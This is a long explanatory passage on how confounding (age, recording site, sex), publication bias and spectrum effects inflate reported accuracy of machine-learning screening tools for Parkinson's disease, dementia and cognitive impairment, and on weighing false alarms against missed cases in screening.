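Vabalas and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower in larger studies. Across 55 studies of autism, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70. Half of the studies had 80 participants or fewer.

Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting combined with publication bias, the tendency for high scores to be published more often than low ones. Small studies' scores vary widely around the true accuracy, so the ones high enough to be published are mostly lucky. The trend alone does not prove this, because larger studies may recruit from more clinics and include milder cases, which would make some of their lower accuracy real. The survey also took the best model from each paper that reported several, which inflates the scores slightly.

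Saidi and colleagues turn the explanation into a model that they can fit to published results. In a study of n people, the accuracy a group observes is

observed accuracy = A + a·nᵇ + w.

A is the accuracy a tool would reach with unlimited data. Both a and b are negative, so a·nᵇ is a penalty that shrinks as the study grows. The last term, w, is random, with an average above zero because of overfitting. Its average and spread both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A group publishes only if its observed accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is lower for large studies.

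One set of values from their simulations is A = 0.78, a = −1.24 and b = −0.76, with an average inflation of 0.45/√n and a spread of 0.5/√n. The example also assumes that research groups testing 40 people publish only results above 80%, while all groups testing 1,000 people publish.

| | 40 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Average accuracy that groups observe | 78% | 79% |
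| Average accuracy in print | 86% | 79% |

The tools improve with more data while the published figures get worse, as in the speech studies.

To correct published results, Saidi and colleagues estimate the publication threshold from the lowest published accuracies at each study size. They then search for the accuracy curve that best reproduces the average and spread of the results above that threshold. In simulations where the true curve was known, the method recovered it closely. Most of the published accuracies for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and from speech were above the corrected curve's upper confidence limit.

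There is less evidence to check the corrected figures against. For brain scans, the estimated limit for Alzheimer's disease was 88% (confidence interval 84–96%), and a later study of 85,721 reported 91%. For schizophrenia the limit was 73% (70–81%), and a study of 1,100 reported 80%. For autism it was 87% (80–93%), but a study of 1,026 reported only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism model had room for improvement, but it is at least as likely that the correction was too small.

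The better solution is to publish the missing results. Saidi and colleagues want journals to accept papers that report low accuracies. For example, *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports a large study with negative results. It also reports that dividing the data by record instead of by person can inflate performance considerably, and that earlier studies often overlooked this choice or did not document it. Preregistration also helps, because researchers publicly file their features, models, threshold and planned number of participants before they see the data, so readers can tell the planned analysis from one chosen after many attempts.

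Preregistration does not fix a flawed plan, though, and neither it nor the statistical correction can remove a bias that is the same at every sample size. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a model relies on a stand-in for the diagnosis. If the patients in a field are usually older than the controls, age will raise scores as much in a study of 1,000 people as in a study of 40.

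## When a classifier detects age instead of disease

Patients in studies of dementia and Parkinson's disease are usually older than the healthy controls. Voice and gait also change with healthy ageing, so a classifier can separate the two groups by picking out the older people. Splitting the data by person and nesting the cross-validation do not prevent this, because the training and test sets both contain the same age gap.

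Age is a confounder here because it is linked to both the measurements and the diagnosis, which creates an association between them that the disease did not cause. Part of the age gap between patients and controls comes from who enrols. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) notes that people with a disease are usually more motivated to join a study than people without it. In mPower, the iPhone study of Parkinson's disease, patients averaged about 60 years old and controls about 35 (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity*, 2021).

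Leaving age out of the program's inputs does not solve the problem. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) found that most acoustic features in recordings of people with a chronic lung disease were only weakly related to age. A flexible model can still combine many such features into a good estimate of a person's age.

### A baseline from age and sex

The easiest check is a demographic-only baseline. Researchers train a simple model on facts such as age and sex, test it on the same data splits as the AI model, and compare the two scores.

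Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, used the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection of recordings from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The 106 people with Parkinson's disease averaged 72 years old, and the 73 with dementia averaged 75. Both groups were compared with the same 148 healthy controls, who averaged 45. The AI model had 86.4 million adjustable parameters and analysed spectrograms, which are images of how the frequencies in a sound change over time.

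For Parkinson's disease, age alone had an AUC of 0.875 and the AI voice model had 0.843. For dementia, the figures were 0.905 and 0.895. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the comparison does not prove that age works better, but the voice model had no measurable advantage over age alone. The two results are not independent, because both depend on the same young control group.

This check takes very little work. Summer school participants with no experience in voice research noticed the age problem in the Bridge2AI data within hours. Yet Shukla and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies of voice in Parkinson's disease and found that only seven gave the ages of both patients and controls, and none reported a baseline that used only demographic data.

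Gait research has the same weakness. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, re-examined a widely used public set of five-minute walks recorded with force sensors under the feet. It contains 16 healthy controls, 15 people with Parkinson's disease, 19 with Huntington's disease (an inherited disease that causes involuntary movements) and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which destroys the nerves that control muscles). Half of the controls were 35 or younger, but the median age of the Parkinson's patients was 68.

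The gait model used 37 features of each person's stride to sort people into the four groups. Its AUC, averaged over the groups, was 0.832. A model given only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index reached 0.812, and the difference could easily be chance. Some of the second model's performance reflects who happened to be recruited, since 14 of the 16 controls were women, compared with 3 of the 13 people with ALS. For recognising Parkinson's disease, age alone (0.832) did better than all 37 gait features (0.699).

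The researchers shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and retrained the gait model each time, and no retrained version matched the original's score. This test rules out luck, but a model that had learned only age would also pass it, because shuffling breaks the link between diagnosis and age.

The baseline must also be fitted with a type of model that suits it. Wang, Xia and Zhang first fitted the five body and age variables with a random forest, the type that worked best for the gait features, and obtained only 0.751. A simpler linear model gave the 0.812. If they had tried only the random forest, the gait model would have appeared clearly better.

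The best baseline variable depends on the cohort. In a second public dataset, with 63 Parkinson's patients and 47 controls of similar age, the age baseline fell to 0.545, close to guessing. Walking speed alone reached 0.746, and the full gait model reached 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two ran from −0.02 to 0.19, so 110 people were too few to show whether the other gait measurements improved on speed alone.

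### Testing within a narrow age range

Even if a baseline performs as well as the AI model, the model may have learned more than age. To check, researchers can test it on people of similar ages. Shukla and colleagues did this by narrowing the age range in steps.

| People tested | Parkinson's: age alone | Parkinson's: voice model | Dementia: age alone | Dementia: voice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
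| All ages | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| Ages 55–85 | 0.655 | 0.805 | 0.727 | 0.839 |
| Ages 60–80 | 0.568 | 0.787 | 0.598 | 0.809 |

Among people aged 60 to 80, age poorly predicts who has Parkinson's disease, but the voice model still ranks a patient above a control 79% of the time. That model was trained on the whole group, in which patients and controls differed in age, so the researchers also trained a new one on only the 129 people in this range. It scored 0.798, although its scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five test groups.

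Besides age, the recording site could reveal the diagnosis in these data. All 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison and all 70 in the dementia comparison were patients, so a model could classify them all correctly, whatever their age, by recognising the sound of a Canadian clinic's microphone or room. Among Americans aged 60 to 80, the AUC for Parkinson's disease fell to 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider their least confounded estimate. It comes from 39 patients and 45 controls, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.84. Differences between the American sites may still affect the estimate, because the dataset does not identify the sites. The researchers also used the test groups to decide when to stop training, which would raise all the voice model's scores a little.

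The same step is impossible for dementia because only two Americans aged 60 to 80 in the dataset had it. The 0.809 could therefore reflect the disease, the country or both.

In the second gait dataset, a model could tell from the gait features alone which of two sites had recorded a person, with an AUC of 0.949. This did not help with the diagnosis, because the proportion of patients was similar at both sites. If one site had recruited most of the patients, the same features would have produced a high diagnostic score by identifying the site rather than the disease.

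Even the amount of data a person supplies can reveal the diagnosis. Sieberts and colleagues found that patients in mPower did more walking tests than controls. When Shukla and colleagues used every speaking task instead of the eight they had selected, the AUC for Parkinson's disease rose to 0.942. They suspect the model learned from which tasks people had completed.

Another result from the Bridge2AI data is harder to interpret. The AUC for Parkinson's disease fell to 0.618 when the researchers applied the model to spectrograms from an earlier release of the dataset, made from the same people's recordings with different settings. They attribute the drop to the processing. But the comparison group also changed, from healthy controls to all 381 participants without Parkinson's disease, many of whom had other conditions.

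### Matching patients with controls

Matching is stricter than limiting the age range because it pairs each patient with a control of nearly the same age and, usually, the same sex. Among the Americans aged 60 to 80, Shukla and colleagues matched 28 of the 39 patients. Age alone then scored 0.504, and the voice model scored 0.760, up from 0.726 before matching. That rise does not show that the model improved, since the 56 matched people are a subset of the same 84 and the confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.88.

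Claims that groups are matched for age need checking. The researchers who collected the lung disease recordings reported average ages of 72.0 for patients and 72.1 for controls. Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted each person once and found that the patients were 7.7 years older on average. They suspect that the original averages counted recordings instead of people, since one 80-year-old control supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings.

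Matching patients and controls on average age is not enough. If the patients are all about 70 and the controls are a mixture of 50-year-olds and 90-year-olds, the average ages can be equal, but a model can still pick out the patients by age. Kafentzis and Arvaniti test how well raw age alone separates patients from controls in the matched group, and accept the matching only if the AUC is close to 0.5. In their matched cohorts it was 0.510.

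They also found that the AUC of models trained with people's ages fell by 0.11 on average after matching, while the AUC of models trained without ages hardly changed. The models trained with ages had apparently relied on them and learned less from the voice. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because there were only about 24 matched pairs.

Matching patients and controls by age can also change other things that affect a classifier's accuracy. In *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, Brenner, van Alen and colleagues tested voice models on mPower, keeping each person's recordings together when they split the data. Accuracy was about 71% on the full data and 61% after they discarded half of it to balance age and gender. Discarding a random half left accuracy at 70%, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop. But they also balanced the numbers of patients and controls,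 which lowers the accuracy of simply guessing the larger group and may account for some of the ten-point drop.

In the first gait dataset, matching all four groups by age left only 28 people, seven in each. The full gait model kept an AUC of 0.791. A version without the nine features that directly reflect walking speed, such as average stride time, fell to 0.585 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.72). One person can noticeably change the result in a sample this small, so the figure is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

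### Adjusting inside the training folds

When matching would discard too many people, researchers can adjust the measurements instead. For each gait feature, they fit a line that predicts its value from age and walking speed, subtract the prediction, and give the classifier what remains. As with choosing features, they must fit the line on the training group alone, then apply it unchanged to the test group.

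When Wang, Xia and Zhang made this adjustment within every fold, the AUC of their gait model fell from 0.832 to 0.756. Removing the nine speed features without any adjustment gave 0.755. Both are slightly above the 0.743 for a model using only age and speed, with no gait recording.

The subtraction can add information about age, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) report in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a feature is zero for almost everyone. After researchers subtract a small amount for each year of age, the adjusted feature mostly encodes the person's age, and a flexible model can use it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) suggests a test. Researchers shuffle the features between people, which destroys any real link with the diagnosis, and then run the adjustment and cross-validation as before. If the score is still above chance, the adjustment may be leaking information.

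### When the adjustment removes a symptom

Adjustment can also make a score too low. Parkinson's disease slows people down, so subtracting the effect of walking speed removes part of the disease's effect. *Gait parameters of Parkinson's disease compared with healthy controls* pooled 69 studies with 2,932 participants and found that patients walked about 0.17 metres per second slower. Correcting for publication bias reduced the gap, measured in standard deviations, by about a third. Patoz, Malatesta and Burtscher (2023) accept that slowness is inherent to the disease, but in *Isolating the speed factor is crucial in gait analysis for Parkinson's disease* they compared patients with controls who walked at the same speed, because slowness could also explain other differences in gait.

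The data usually don't show which view is right. *Independent Associations of Stroke and Sarcopenia-Related Phenotype with Lower-Limb Strength and Gait* describes the same difficulty in people who have had a stroke. Their gait differed from other people's, but the difference was no longer detectable after adjusting for walking speed. Slow walking might cause the gait differences, or damage to the nervous system might cause both the slow walking and the differences.

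Disease can change how fast someone walks but not how old they are, so matching patients and controls on speed can remove a symptom, while matching on age can't. Adjusting for age statistically is riskier than matching when the groups' ages barely overlap. If nearly all the controls are under 50 and nearly all the patients are over 60, fitting a line will count the whole difference between the groups as an effect of age, including the part due to disease. Recruiting older controls avoids this problem.

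Walking speed is better treated as a competing test. A nurse can measure it with a stopwatch, so a sensor with 37 features has to do better than the stopwatch to justify its cost, even if slowness is a real symptom. Slowness is also not specific to Parkinson's disease. The gait model's most confident mistake was labelling a slow-walking Parkinson's patient as having ALS, mainly because each stride took a long time and each foot stayed on the ground for long periods. Arthritis or heart failure could cause similar mistakes in ordinary older people.

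Two results held up under these checks. For Parkinson's disease, the voice model predicted the disease better than age did in every age-restricted comparison, with AUCs between 0.760 and 0.805. The least confounded estimate, from Americans aged 60 to 80, was lower, at 0.726. In the gait data, the model detected Huntington's disease with an AUC of 0.812 before adjustment for age and speed and 0.804 after it. The version without speed features still scored 0.789 for Huntington's in the 28 age-matched people. The useful features described irregular walking, such as large variations in stride time, which fits earlier descriptions of the disease. Only 19 people with Huntington's disease took part, and the second gait dataset had none, so nobody has yet confirmed the result in another cohort.

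### Who gets flagged

Suppose that in the invented study, 15 of the 20 patients and none of the 20 controls are 68 or older. A program that flags everyone aged 68 or over will flag those 15 patients and no one else. It will have 75% sensitivity, 100% specificity and 100% precision, the same as the original tool at its higher threshold.

A clinic then uses this program on 2,000 people aged 60 to 85, of whom 100 are ill. If 75 of the ill people and 1,140 of the 1,900 healthy people are 68 or older, the program flags all 1,215 of them. Its precision is 6%, barely above the 5% that flagging people at random would give. The 25 ill people it misses are all aged 60 to 67, and they may have the most years of illness ahead of them.

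Real tools are rarely this bad, because most detect some disease as well as age. But if the scores of patients and controls follow bell curves of the same width, a tool with 80% specificity finds about 72% of patients when its AUC is 0.843 and about 50% when its AUC is 0.726. A threshold that gives 80% specificity in controls with an average age of 45 will give lower specificity in healthy 75-year-olds, whose voices sound more like the patients'.

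Sieberts and colleagues found a related problem in a contest to detect Parkinson's disease from mPower walking tests, with patients and controls matched by age. A baseline using age and gender scored 0.627. Only 2 of the 36 entries were significantly better, and the best scored 0.868. Among people aged 75 and over, the baseline beat all the top entries. That was the smallest group, so the comparison is uncertain, but these are among the people a screening programme would most need to classify correctly.

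## What happens when tools are tried on new people

A classifier that has learned to detect disease instead of age can still perform worse at another clinic, where the patients, their habits, the equipment and the diagnostic rules may all differ. External validation measures this drop, but much of the research on tools for mild cognitive impairment (MCI) has been done in specialist settings. Of the 71 studies that Byeon reviewed, 38 took place in specialist clinics or research centres and 22 targeted primary care or community screening.

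### Milder patients and less healthy controls

Screening reaches people whose illness nobody has noticed yet, and their illness is usually milder than that of patients at specialist clinics. The resulting change in sensitivity and specificity is called the spectrum effect.

Suppose 10 of the 20 patients in the invented study have established disease and 10 have mild disease. At its higher threshold, the tool flags all 10 established cases and 5 of the mild ones, so its sensitivity is 75%. Now suppose a general practice has 100 patients with the disease, 80 of them with mild cases. The same tool flags all 20 established cases and half of the mild ones, so its sensitivity falls to 60%. The AUC would fall too, because a patient with mild disease is less likely than one with established disease to score above a healthy person.

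The controls matter as much, and researchers usually recruit unusually healthy ones. *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection* used two such groups. The German researchers excluded anyone with a psychiatric or neurological condition, and then four more people whose tests suggested mild cognitive impairment. The British researchers excluded people with a stroke, a significant disability or a family history of Parkinson's disease. A group of ordinary older people will include people with all of these, as well as people with arthritis or poor sleep.

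Suppose the general practice also has 1,900 patients without the disease. Half of them have another condition that affects speech or movement, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of that half and none of the other half. It then raises 95 false alarms alongside its 60 correct flags, so its precision is 39%, although it raised no false alarms among the study's 20 healthy controls.

Programs that read medical records show a similar gap. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* (Colonel, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which such programs were good at identifying patients with known impairment but poor at finding new cases.

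### Wrist movement and early Parkinson's disease

In 2023, Schalkamp and colleagues reported that a week of wrist-movement data could distinguish future Parkinson's patients from healthy people up to seven years before diagnosis. Their data came from UK Biobank, which had invited 9 million people by post. About 500,000 joined, and some 104,000 of them later supplied a week of accelerometer recordings. Schalkamp and colleagues counted people as prodromal if their health records included a Parkinson's diagnosis made at least two years after the recording. They trained five models on 113 such people and 113 controls of the same age and sex.

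In a follow-up, Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues applied the five models to a German and a British group. In both groups, a sleep laboratory had confirmed that the prodromal participants had REM sleep behaviour disorder.

| | UK Biobank | German group | British group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodromal people | 113 | 60 | 61 |
| Controls | 113 | 23 | 20 |
| Evidence of early disease | Parkinson's in health records two or more years later | Sleep laboratory | Sleep laboratory |
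| Average AUC | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hours in which prodromal people moved significantly less | All from 7 am to midnight | None | Four, between 4 pm and 10 pm |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the drop in AUC from 0.72 to 0.59 lowers sensitivity at 80% specificity from about 50% to about 30%.

Kahl and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to UK Biobank's diagnosis dates, which often run several years late. A woman who wore the sensor in 2014 and whose records first mention Parkinson's disease in 2017 counts as prodromal. But if a doctor had diagnosed her in 2013, the models learned from the movements of someone who already had the disease. With enough cases like hers, the models would seem to predict Parkinson's when they were detecting its early stages. The German and British researchers had examined their participants and followed them over time, so they were less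 likely to include people with unrecognised Parkinson's.

Besides late dates, another possible cause is that people with REM sleep behaviour disorder can wait much longer for a diagnosis than the UK Biobank patients, who were all within several years of a recorded one. Lopes and colleagues cite a rate of about 6.3% a year for developing Parkinson's disease or a related condition, so about 37% would do so within seven years. If the models ranked those 37% as well as they had ranked the UK Biobank patients (an AUC of 0.72) and could not tell the other 63% from healthy people (0.5), the AUC for the whole group would be 0.37 × 0.72 + 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.58. That is close to what the researchers found.

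On either explanation, the models respond to illness that is near or already present, rather than to a sign that appears a decade ahead. Following the German and British participants would help show which explanation is right. If those with high scores are diagnosed first, the models give some warning, though not as early as the sleep disorder does.

Kahl and colleagues also think national habits, such as how people travel, exercise and arrange their day, contribute to the drop but can't explain all of it. The models do rely on measures that habits can affect. The five most influential measures included the longest daily stretch of sitting or lying still and the number of daytime gaps that the software had filled in, which probably reflects when people took the sensor off. None of the five differed between patients and controls in the German group, and only the longest still stretch differed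 in the British group.

The evidence against the models is weaker than it looks from the AUCs. The published confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.62 for the German group and 0.59 to 0.65 for the British, cover only the variation among the five models and leave out the uncertainty from having so few people. A standard approximation that includes this uncertainty gives about 0.46 to 0.72 for the German group and 0.48 to 0.76 for the British. In the researchers' tests, only the German drop was statistically significant.

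The comparison has other flaws. The researchers could not compute five of the models' 81 variables for the new groups, and these carried about 7% of the total weight. In the British group, 70% of the patients but 40% of the controls were men. Kahl and colleagues also acknowledge that the sleep disorder is an imperfect stand-in for early Parkinson's disease, since not everyone with the disorder develops Parkinson's.

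### A tool that mostly held up

ActiTect, the wrist-sensor program for REM sleep behaviour disorder, did better. Its AUC was 0.95 in development and at least 0.84 in all three later tests. Bertram and colleagues drew their German training group and Oxford test group from the same two projects that supplied Kahl's participants, so wrist recordings from these people contain a usable signal that the UK Biobank models failed to detect.

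Much of the gap is explained by the tools' different purposes. ActiTect detects jerky, irregular movement during sleep, which is the disorder itself, and its developers trained it on sleep-laboratory diagnoses like those in the tests. The UK Biobank models were trained to predict a different diagnosis, taken from health records, and most of their strongest measures concerned the daytime. A tool is more accurate in a new clinic when that clinic defines the condition as the tool's developers did.

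However, good ranking did not mean few false alarms. The counts for people with the isolated disorder and healthy controls are approximate and were calculated from the published scores. The last column applies the resulting rates to a population in which 2% have the disorder, the figure Bertram and colleagues use.

| Test group | Patients' recordings flagged | Healthy controls' recordings flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
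|---|---|---|---|
| Same site, blinded | 19 of 19 | 4 of 12 | 6% |
| Oxford | 69 of 80 | 6 of 25 | 7% |
| Denmark | 21 of 23 | 0 of 6 | Too few controls to estimate |

The six Danish control recordings came from only three people, with an average age of 51, while the patients with the isolated disorder averaged 66. The Danish group also included people with Parkinson's disease who did not have the sleep disorder. The published scores are consistent with about six false alarms in the Danish group, all among the nine recordings from these Parkinson's patients. This is the spectrum effect among controls, since the tool flagged people with a related illness but not healthy people.

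The Oxford patients and controls were poorly matched by sex. Men made 75 of the 80 recordings from patients with the isolated disorder and 10 of the 25 from controls, so a rule that flagged every man would have an AUC of 0.77. ActiTect probably did not learn such a rule, because most of the patients and most of the controls in its training group were men. Its AUC at Oxford could still be inflated if men move more vigorously in their sleep.

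Training on data from more centres did not help much. Bertram and colleagues retrained the program on several centres at a time and tested it on the one left out. The AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 for the German, Oxford and Danish groups, but at Oxford the average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 81% to 73%. The researchers attributed this to less accurate probabilities, which matter when a threshold is used to decide who is flagged. They had built their own program because an earlier published one transferred poorly to their groups.

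A change of equipment is the least tested step. Bertram and colleagues tried the program on another group's recordings of 28 sleep-clinic patients, each made over a single night with a different brand of sensor. The program's sleep and waking times were off by an average of 134 minutes, against about 35 with the original sensor. The researchers report in their results section that the program found two of the three people with the disorder and wrongly flagged five of 23 others, but in their discussion they report one of three and no false alarms. Precision was 29% by the first account and 100% by the second, though with only three patients neither figure would mean much.

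The researchers suggest starting in clinics that already see likely cases, where patients would fill in a questionnaire first and those it picks out would then wear the wrist sensor. They do not recommend the tool for screening everyone.

### Speech at ordinary appointments

Colonel and colleagues came closer to everyday use by recruiting patients aged 55 and over who had a routine appointment at primary care practices in New York. They excluded anyone whose records mentioned MCI or dementia, then wrote to a random selection and telephoned them. Of the 2,894 people they reached, 60% declined and 7% could not complete the questions in English. The 787 who took part had an average age of 67.

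Each patient wore a small microphone during the appointment and took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment afterwards. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second pieces and used Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, to turn the sound of each into numbers. A classifier scored the pieces and combined the scores into one probability per patient. It used the sound of the conversation, not the words.

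The AUC was 0.73 in New York and also 0.73 among 179 patients recruited in the same way in Chicago. Colonel and colleagues attribute this consistency to the wide range of voices and recording conditions in Whisper's training data. The identical microphones and procedures in the two cities must have helped as well. The performance of the model behind *SpeechDETECT* fell more on its second collection of recordings, where the 40% of people with the highest scores included only about 63% of those who were impaired.

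The balance of errors did not transfer so well. The researchers prepared the audio in three ways and set a separate threshold for each.

| Audio | New York: sensitivity, specificity | Chicago: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82%, 52% | 52%, 73% |
| Background noise reduced | 83%, 44% | 68%, 64% |
| Patient's voice only | 84%, 51% | 49%, 74% |

The tool found more than 80% of impaired patients in New York but only between half and two-thirds in Chicago. Even the Chicago figures may be too high, because the Chicago data may have influenced the thresholds. All three versions of the tool had a precision of 30.4% in Chicago, and the researchers had aimed for about 30%. That would be an odd coincidence if the thresholds had been set without the Chicago data.

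After *JAMA Neurology* published the study in June 2026, some coverage misreported the 30% figure. Mesmer, in *AI Speech Analysis Shows Promise for Early Cognitive Impairment Screening, Study Finds*, reports that one model identified about 30% of the patients who had cognitive impairment. The 30% is precision, while sensitivity, the share of impaired patients a model identifies, was 68% for the best version.

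Among 1,000 patients like those in Chicago, about 190 would be impaired. The model would find 130 of them, miss 60 and raise about 295 false alarms. It would flag 43% of patients, and its precision would be about 31%, only 1.6 times the 19% that random flagging would give. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that precision would drop to 16% in a clinic where 10% of patients are impaired.

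As a first filter, the tool would still save some work. Giving the short test only to flagged patients would take about 3.3 tests for each impaired person found, compared with 5.3 if everyone took it. Colonel and colleagues cite a figure that primary care doctors who rely on a routine history and examination miss up to 76% of impaired patients. If that figure is typical, the filter would also improve on current practice.

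The reference diagnosis makes all of these numbers less reliable. The researchers classed people as impaired if they scored at least one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education. If scores follow a bell curve, 16% of healthy people fall that low, and the researchers found 21% in New York. Many of the "impaired" patients may therefore be healthy people with low scores, and no speech program could be expected to recognise them. Language could instead make a program look more accurate than it is, because a program that analyses voices could pick up the accents of people who scored low only because they took the test in a second language.

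### A tablet test in three countries

The highest figure among these newer studies, an AUC of 0.90 for MCI, comes from a tablet test that people take by themselves. *Tablet-based augmented reality test spots mild cognitive impairment in under 15 minutes* (2026) reports that the test combines movement and speech tasks with augmented reality, in which the screen shows virtual objects in the real room. The AUC came from 638 older adults in three countries and was similar in an independent validation group.

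The next table shows the precision the tablet test would have at several prevalences and two possible thresholds, assuming its scores follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width. It includes the speech model, at its Chicago error rates, for comparison.

| Share of people tested who are impaired | Tablet test, 90% specificity (70% sensitivity) | Tablet test, 80% specificity (83% sensitivity) | Speech model, 64% specificity (68% sensitivity) |
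|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 81% | 65% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 32% |
| 10% | 44% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 27% | 18% | 9% |

The first row is typical of a study that recruits equal numbers of patients and controls, and the second and third are closer to primary care. Recruitment also affects the AUC. If the people with MCI came from memory clinics, 0.90 is probably too high for a general practice, where the cases are milder. If the researchers tested volunteers without a diagnosis, as Colonel and colleagues did, the AUC in general practice should be closer to 0.90. The tablet study was also cross-sectional, meaning that it assessed everyone at one point in time. It therefore shows how well the test matches a current diagnosis, but not whether it predicts who will get worse.

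A similar product did badly in a small study of people with another illness. In *Overcoming the diagnostic gap in mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease*, 21 people with Parkinson's disease took the Altoida NeuroMarker, a ten-minute tablet test that uses augmented reality. It flagged all six people whom clinicians had judged to have MCI, and 11 of the other 15. Specificity was 27%, with a confidence interval from 8% to 55%. Precision was 35%, compared with 29% if people had been flagged at random. Some of the 11 may have had an impairment that the clinicians missed. But Parkinson's disease slows the hands, and a test that scores movement on a tablet may count that slowness as a cognitive problem.

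## Weighing false alarms against missed cases

The tablet test that wrongly flagged 11 of 15 people with Parkinson's disease also found all six who had MCI. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those 17 people next, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure. Eleven false alarms are a modest burden for finding six early cases if a flag leads to ten minutes of questions from a nurse, but a heavy one if it leads to a diagnosis in the medical record.

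### What a false alarm costs

The first drawback of a false alarm is more testing. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that rates preventive care for people without symptoms, advises in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that a positive screening test should lead to further examination, which can include blood tests, scans and a psychological assessment. The person may worry in the meantime, and perhaps for much longer. Advisory Board (2020) quotes Benjamin Bensadon, a professor of geriatric medicine, who thinks a positive result can make people wary of their own memory for life.

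That is a clinician's opinion, and the measurements are few and conflicting. The USPSTF found some studies in which people who knew they had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment were more stressed and depressed and had a lower quality of life, and others that found no such link. Many of these people were presumably ill, and there is little evidence about people whom a test flagged by mistake.

A false alarm does more harm if the follow-up examination fails to correct it. A healthy person may then receive a cholinesterase inhibitor, a common type of Alzheimer's drug that can slow the heart and cause falls. Even people correctly diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) don't seem to gain much from the older Alzheimer's drugs. In four trials with 1,919 people with MCI, donepezil (a cholinesterase inhibitor) and memantine did not improve cognition.

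A label can also affect a person's insurance, right to drive and independence. USPSTF's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), the draft plan for the panel's next review, lists all three as harms to look for. The one screening trial in the 2020 review measured only depression and anxiety as harms, so nobody has yet shown how often the other three follow a screening test. For someone who still drives to work, losing a licence could matter far more than a few weeks of anxiety.

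### What a missed case costs

When the tool misses a case, the person is usually no worse off than they would have been without it. Colonel and colleagues note that primary care doctors already miss many impaired patients. The tool adds harm only if its result is falsely reassuring, for instance if a woman whose daughter has noticed her memory lapses puts off seeing a doctor because a phone test found nothing. Otherwise, the harm of a missed case depends on how much early detection would have helped.

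There are good reasons to think that detecting impairment helps. A doctor who knows about it can look for reversible causes and expect the patient to have trouble with complicated treatment plans. The patient can arrange care and finances while still able to make decisions. Undetected impairment can lead to financial mistakes and missed medication, and it burdens families who don't know what is wrong.

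Drugs that target amyloid, such as lecanemab and donanemab, have strengthened the case for early detection since 2020. *Evidence‐based Clinical Practice Guideline on the Use of Blood‐based Biomarkers* describes such treatments as intended for the early symptomatic stage, so someone whose doctor first notices Alzheimer's disease at the moderate stage may have lost the chance to take them. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated Risk Calculator Promises Easily Implemented Prompt for Cognitive Screening* (2025) suggests that many patients may lose that chance before anyone notices symptoms.

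Parkinson's disease has no comparable drug yet, so a missed early case harms the patient less. Virameteekul, Waters and colleagues (*PREDICT‐PD*, 2026) still see some immediate benefits of early identification, such as treating mood and blood pressure problems and preventing injuries during sleep. They also want volunteers for trials of drugs that might slow the disease.

The USPSTF concluded in 2020 that trials had not clearly shown any benefit from screening for cognitive impairment. Cholinesterase inhibitors and memantine improved scores by about 1 to 2.5 points on a 70-point cognitive scale, which doctors would generally not consider important. Training for family carers reduced their burden by 2.5 points on an 88-point scale. Most of the evidence of improvement came from people with moderate dementia, and none of the treatments specifically targeted people whose impairment was found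 by screening.

### The trial of 4,005 people

Only one trial in the 2020 review compared screening with no screening. IU CHOICE, an Indiana University study, randomly assigned 4,005 older adults in primary care to one or the other. Quality of life did not differ between the groups after one, six or twelve months, and health care use and advance care planning were similar after a year. Fowler, Perkins and colleagues (2020), in *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care*, also report no harm from screening, as measured by symptoms of depression and anxiety.

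The absence of harm is reassuring because patients had told earlier researchers that they expected screening to make them depressed or anxious, according to the Regenstrief Institute, where Fowler works. But both results are weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Of the people assessed for eligibility, 38% refused to take part, and 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at twelve months. Most importantly, 66% of the participants who screened positive refused the diagnostic assessment.

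Those refusals made a benefit almost impossible to detect. If one in ten people screened positive, about 34 of every 1,000 in the screening group went on to an assessment. Even if the assessment improved the lives of those 34 by half a standard deviation each, a large effect, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.017 standard deviations. A trial of 4,000 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more, even with no missing data.

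The trial could have missed harm to the flagged people in the same way. If a positive result had made all 100 of them more anxious by half a standard deviation, the group average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations, which the trial would probably not have detected. The trial therefore shows that offering a screening test doesn't upset older people in general, but it gives little evidence about those who receive a false alarm.

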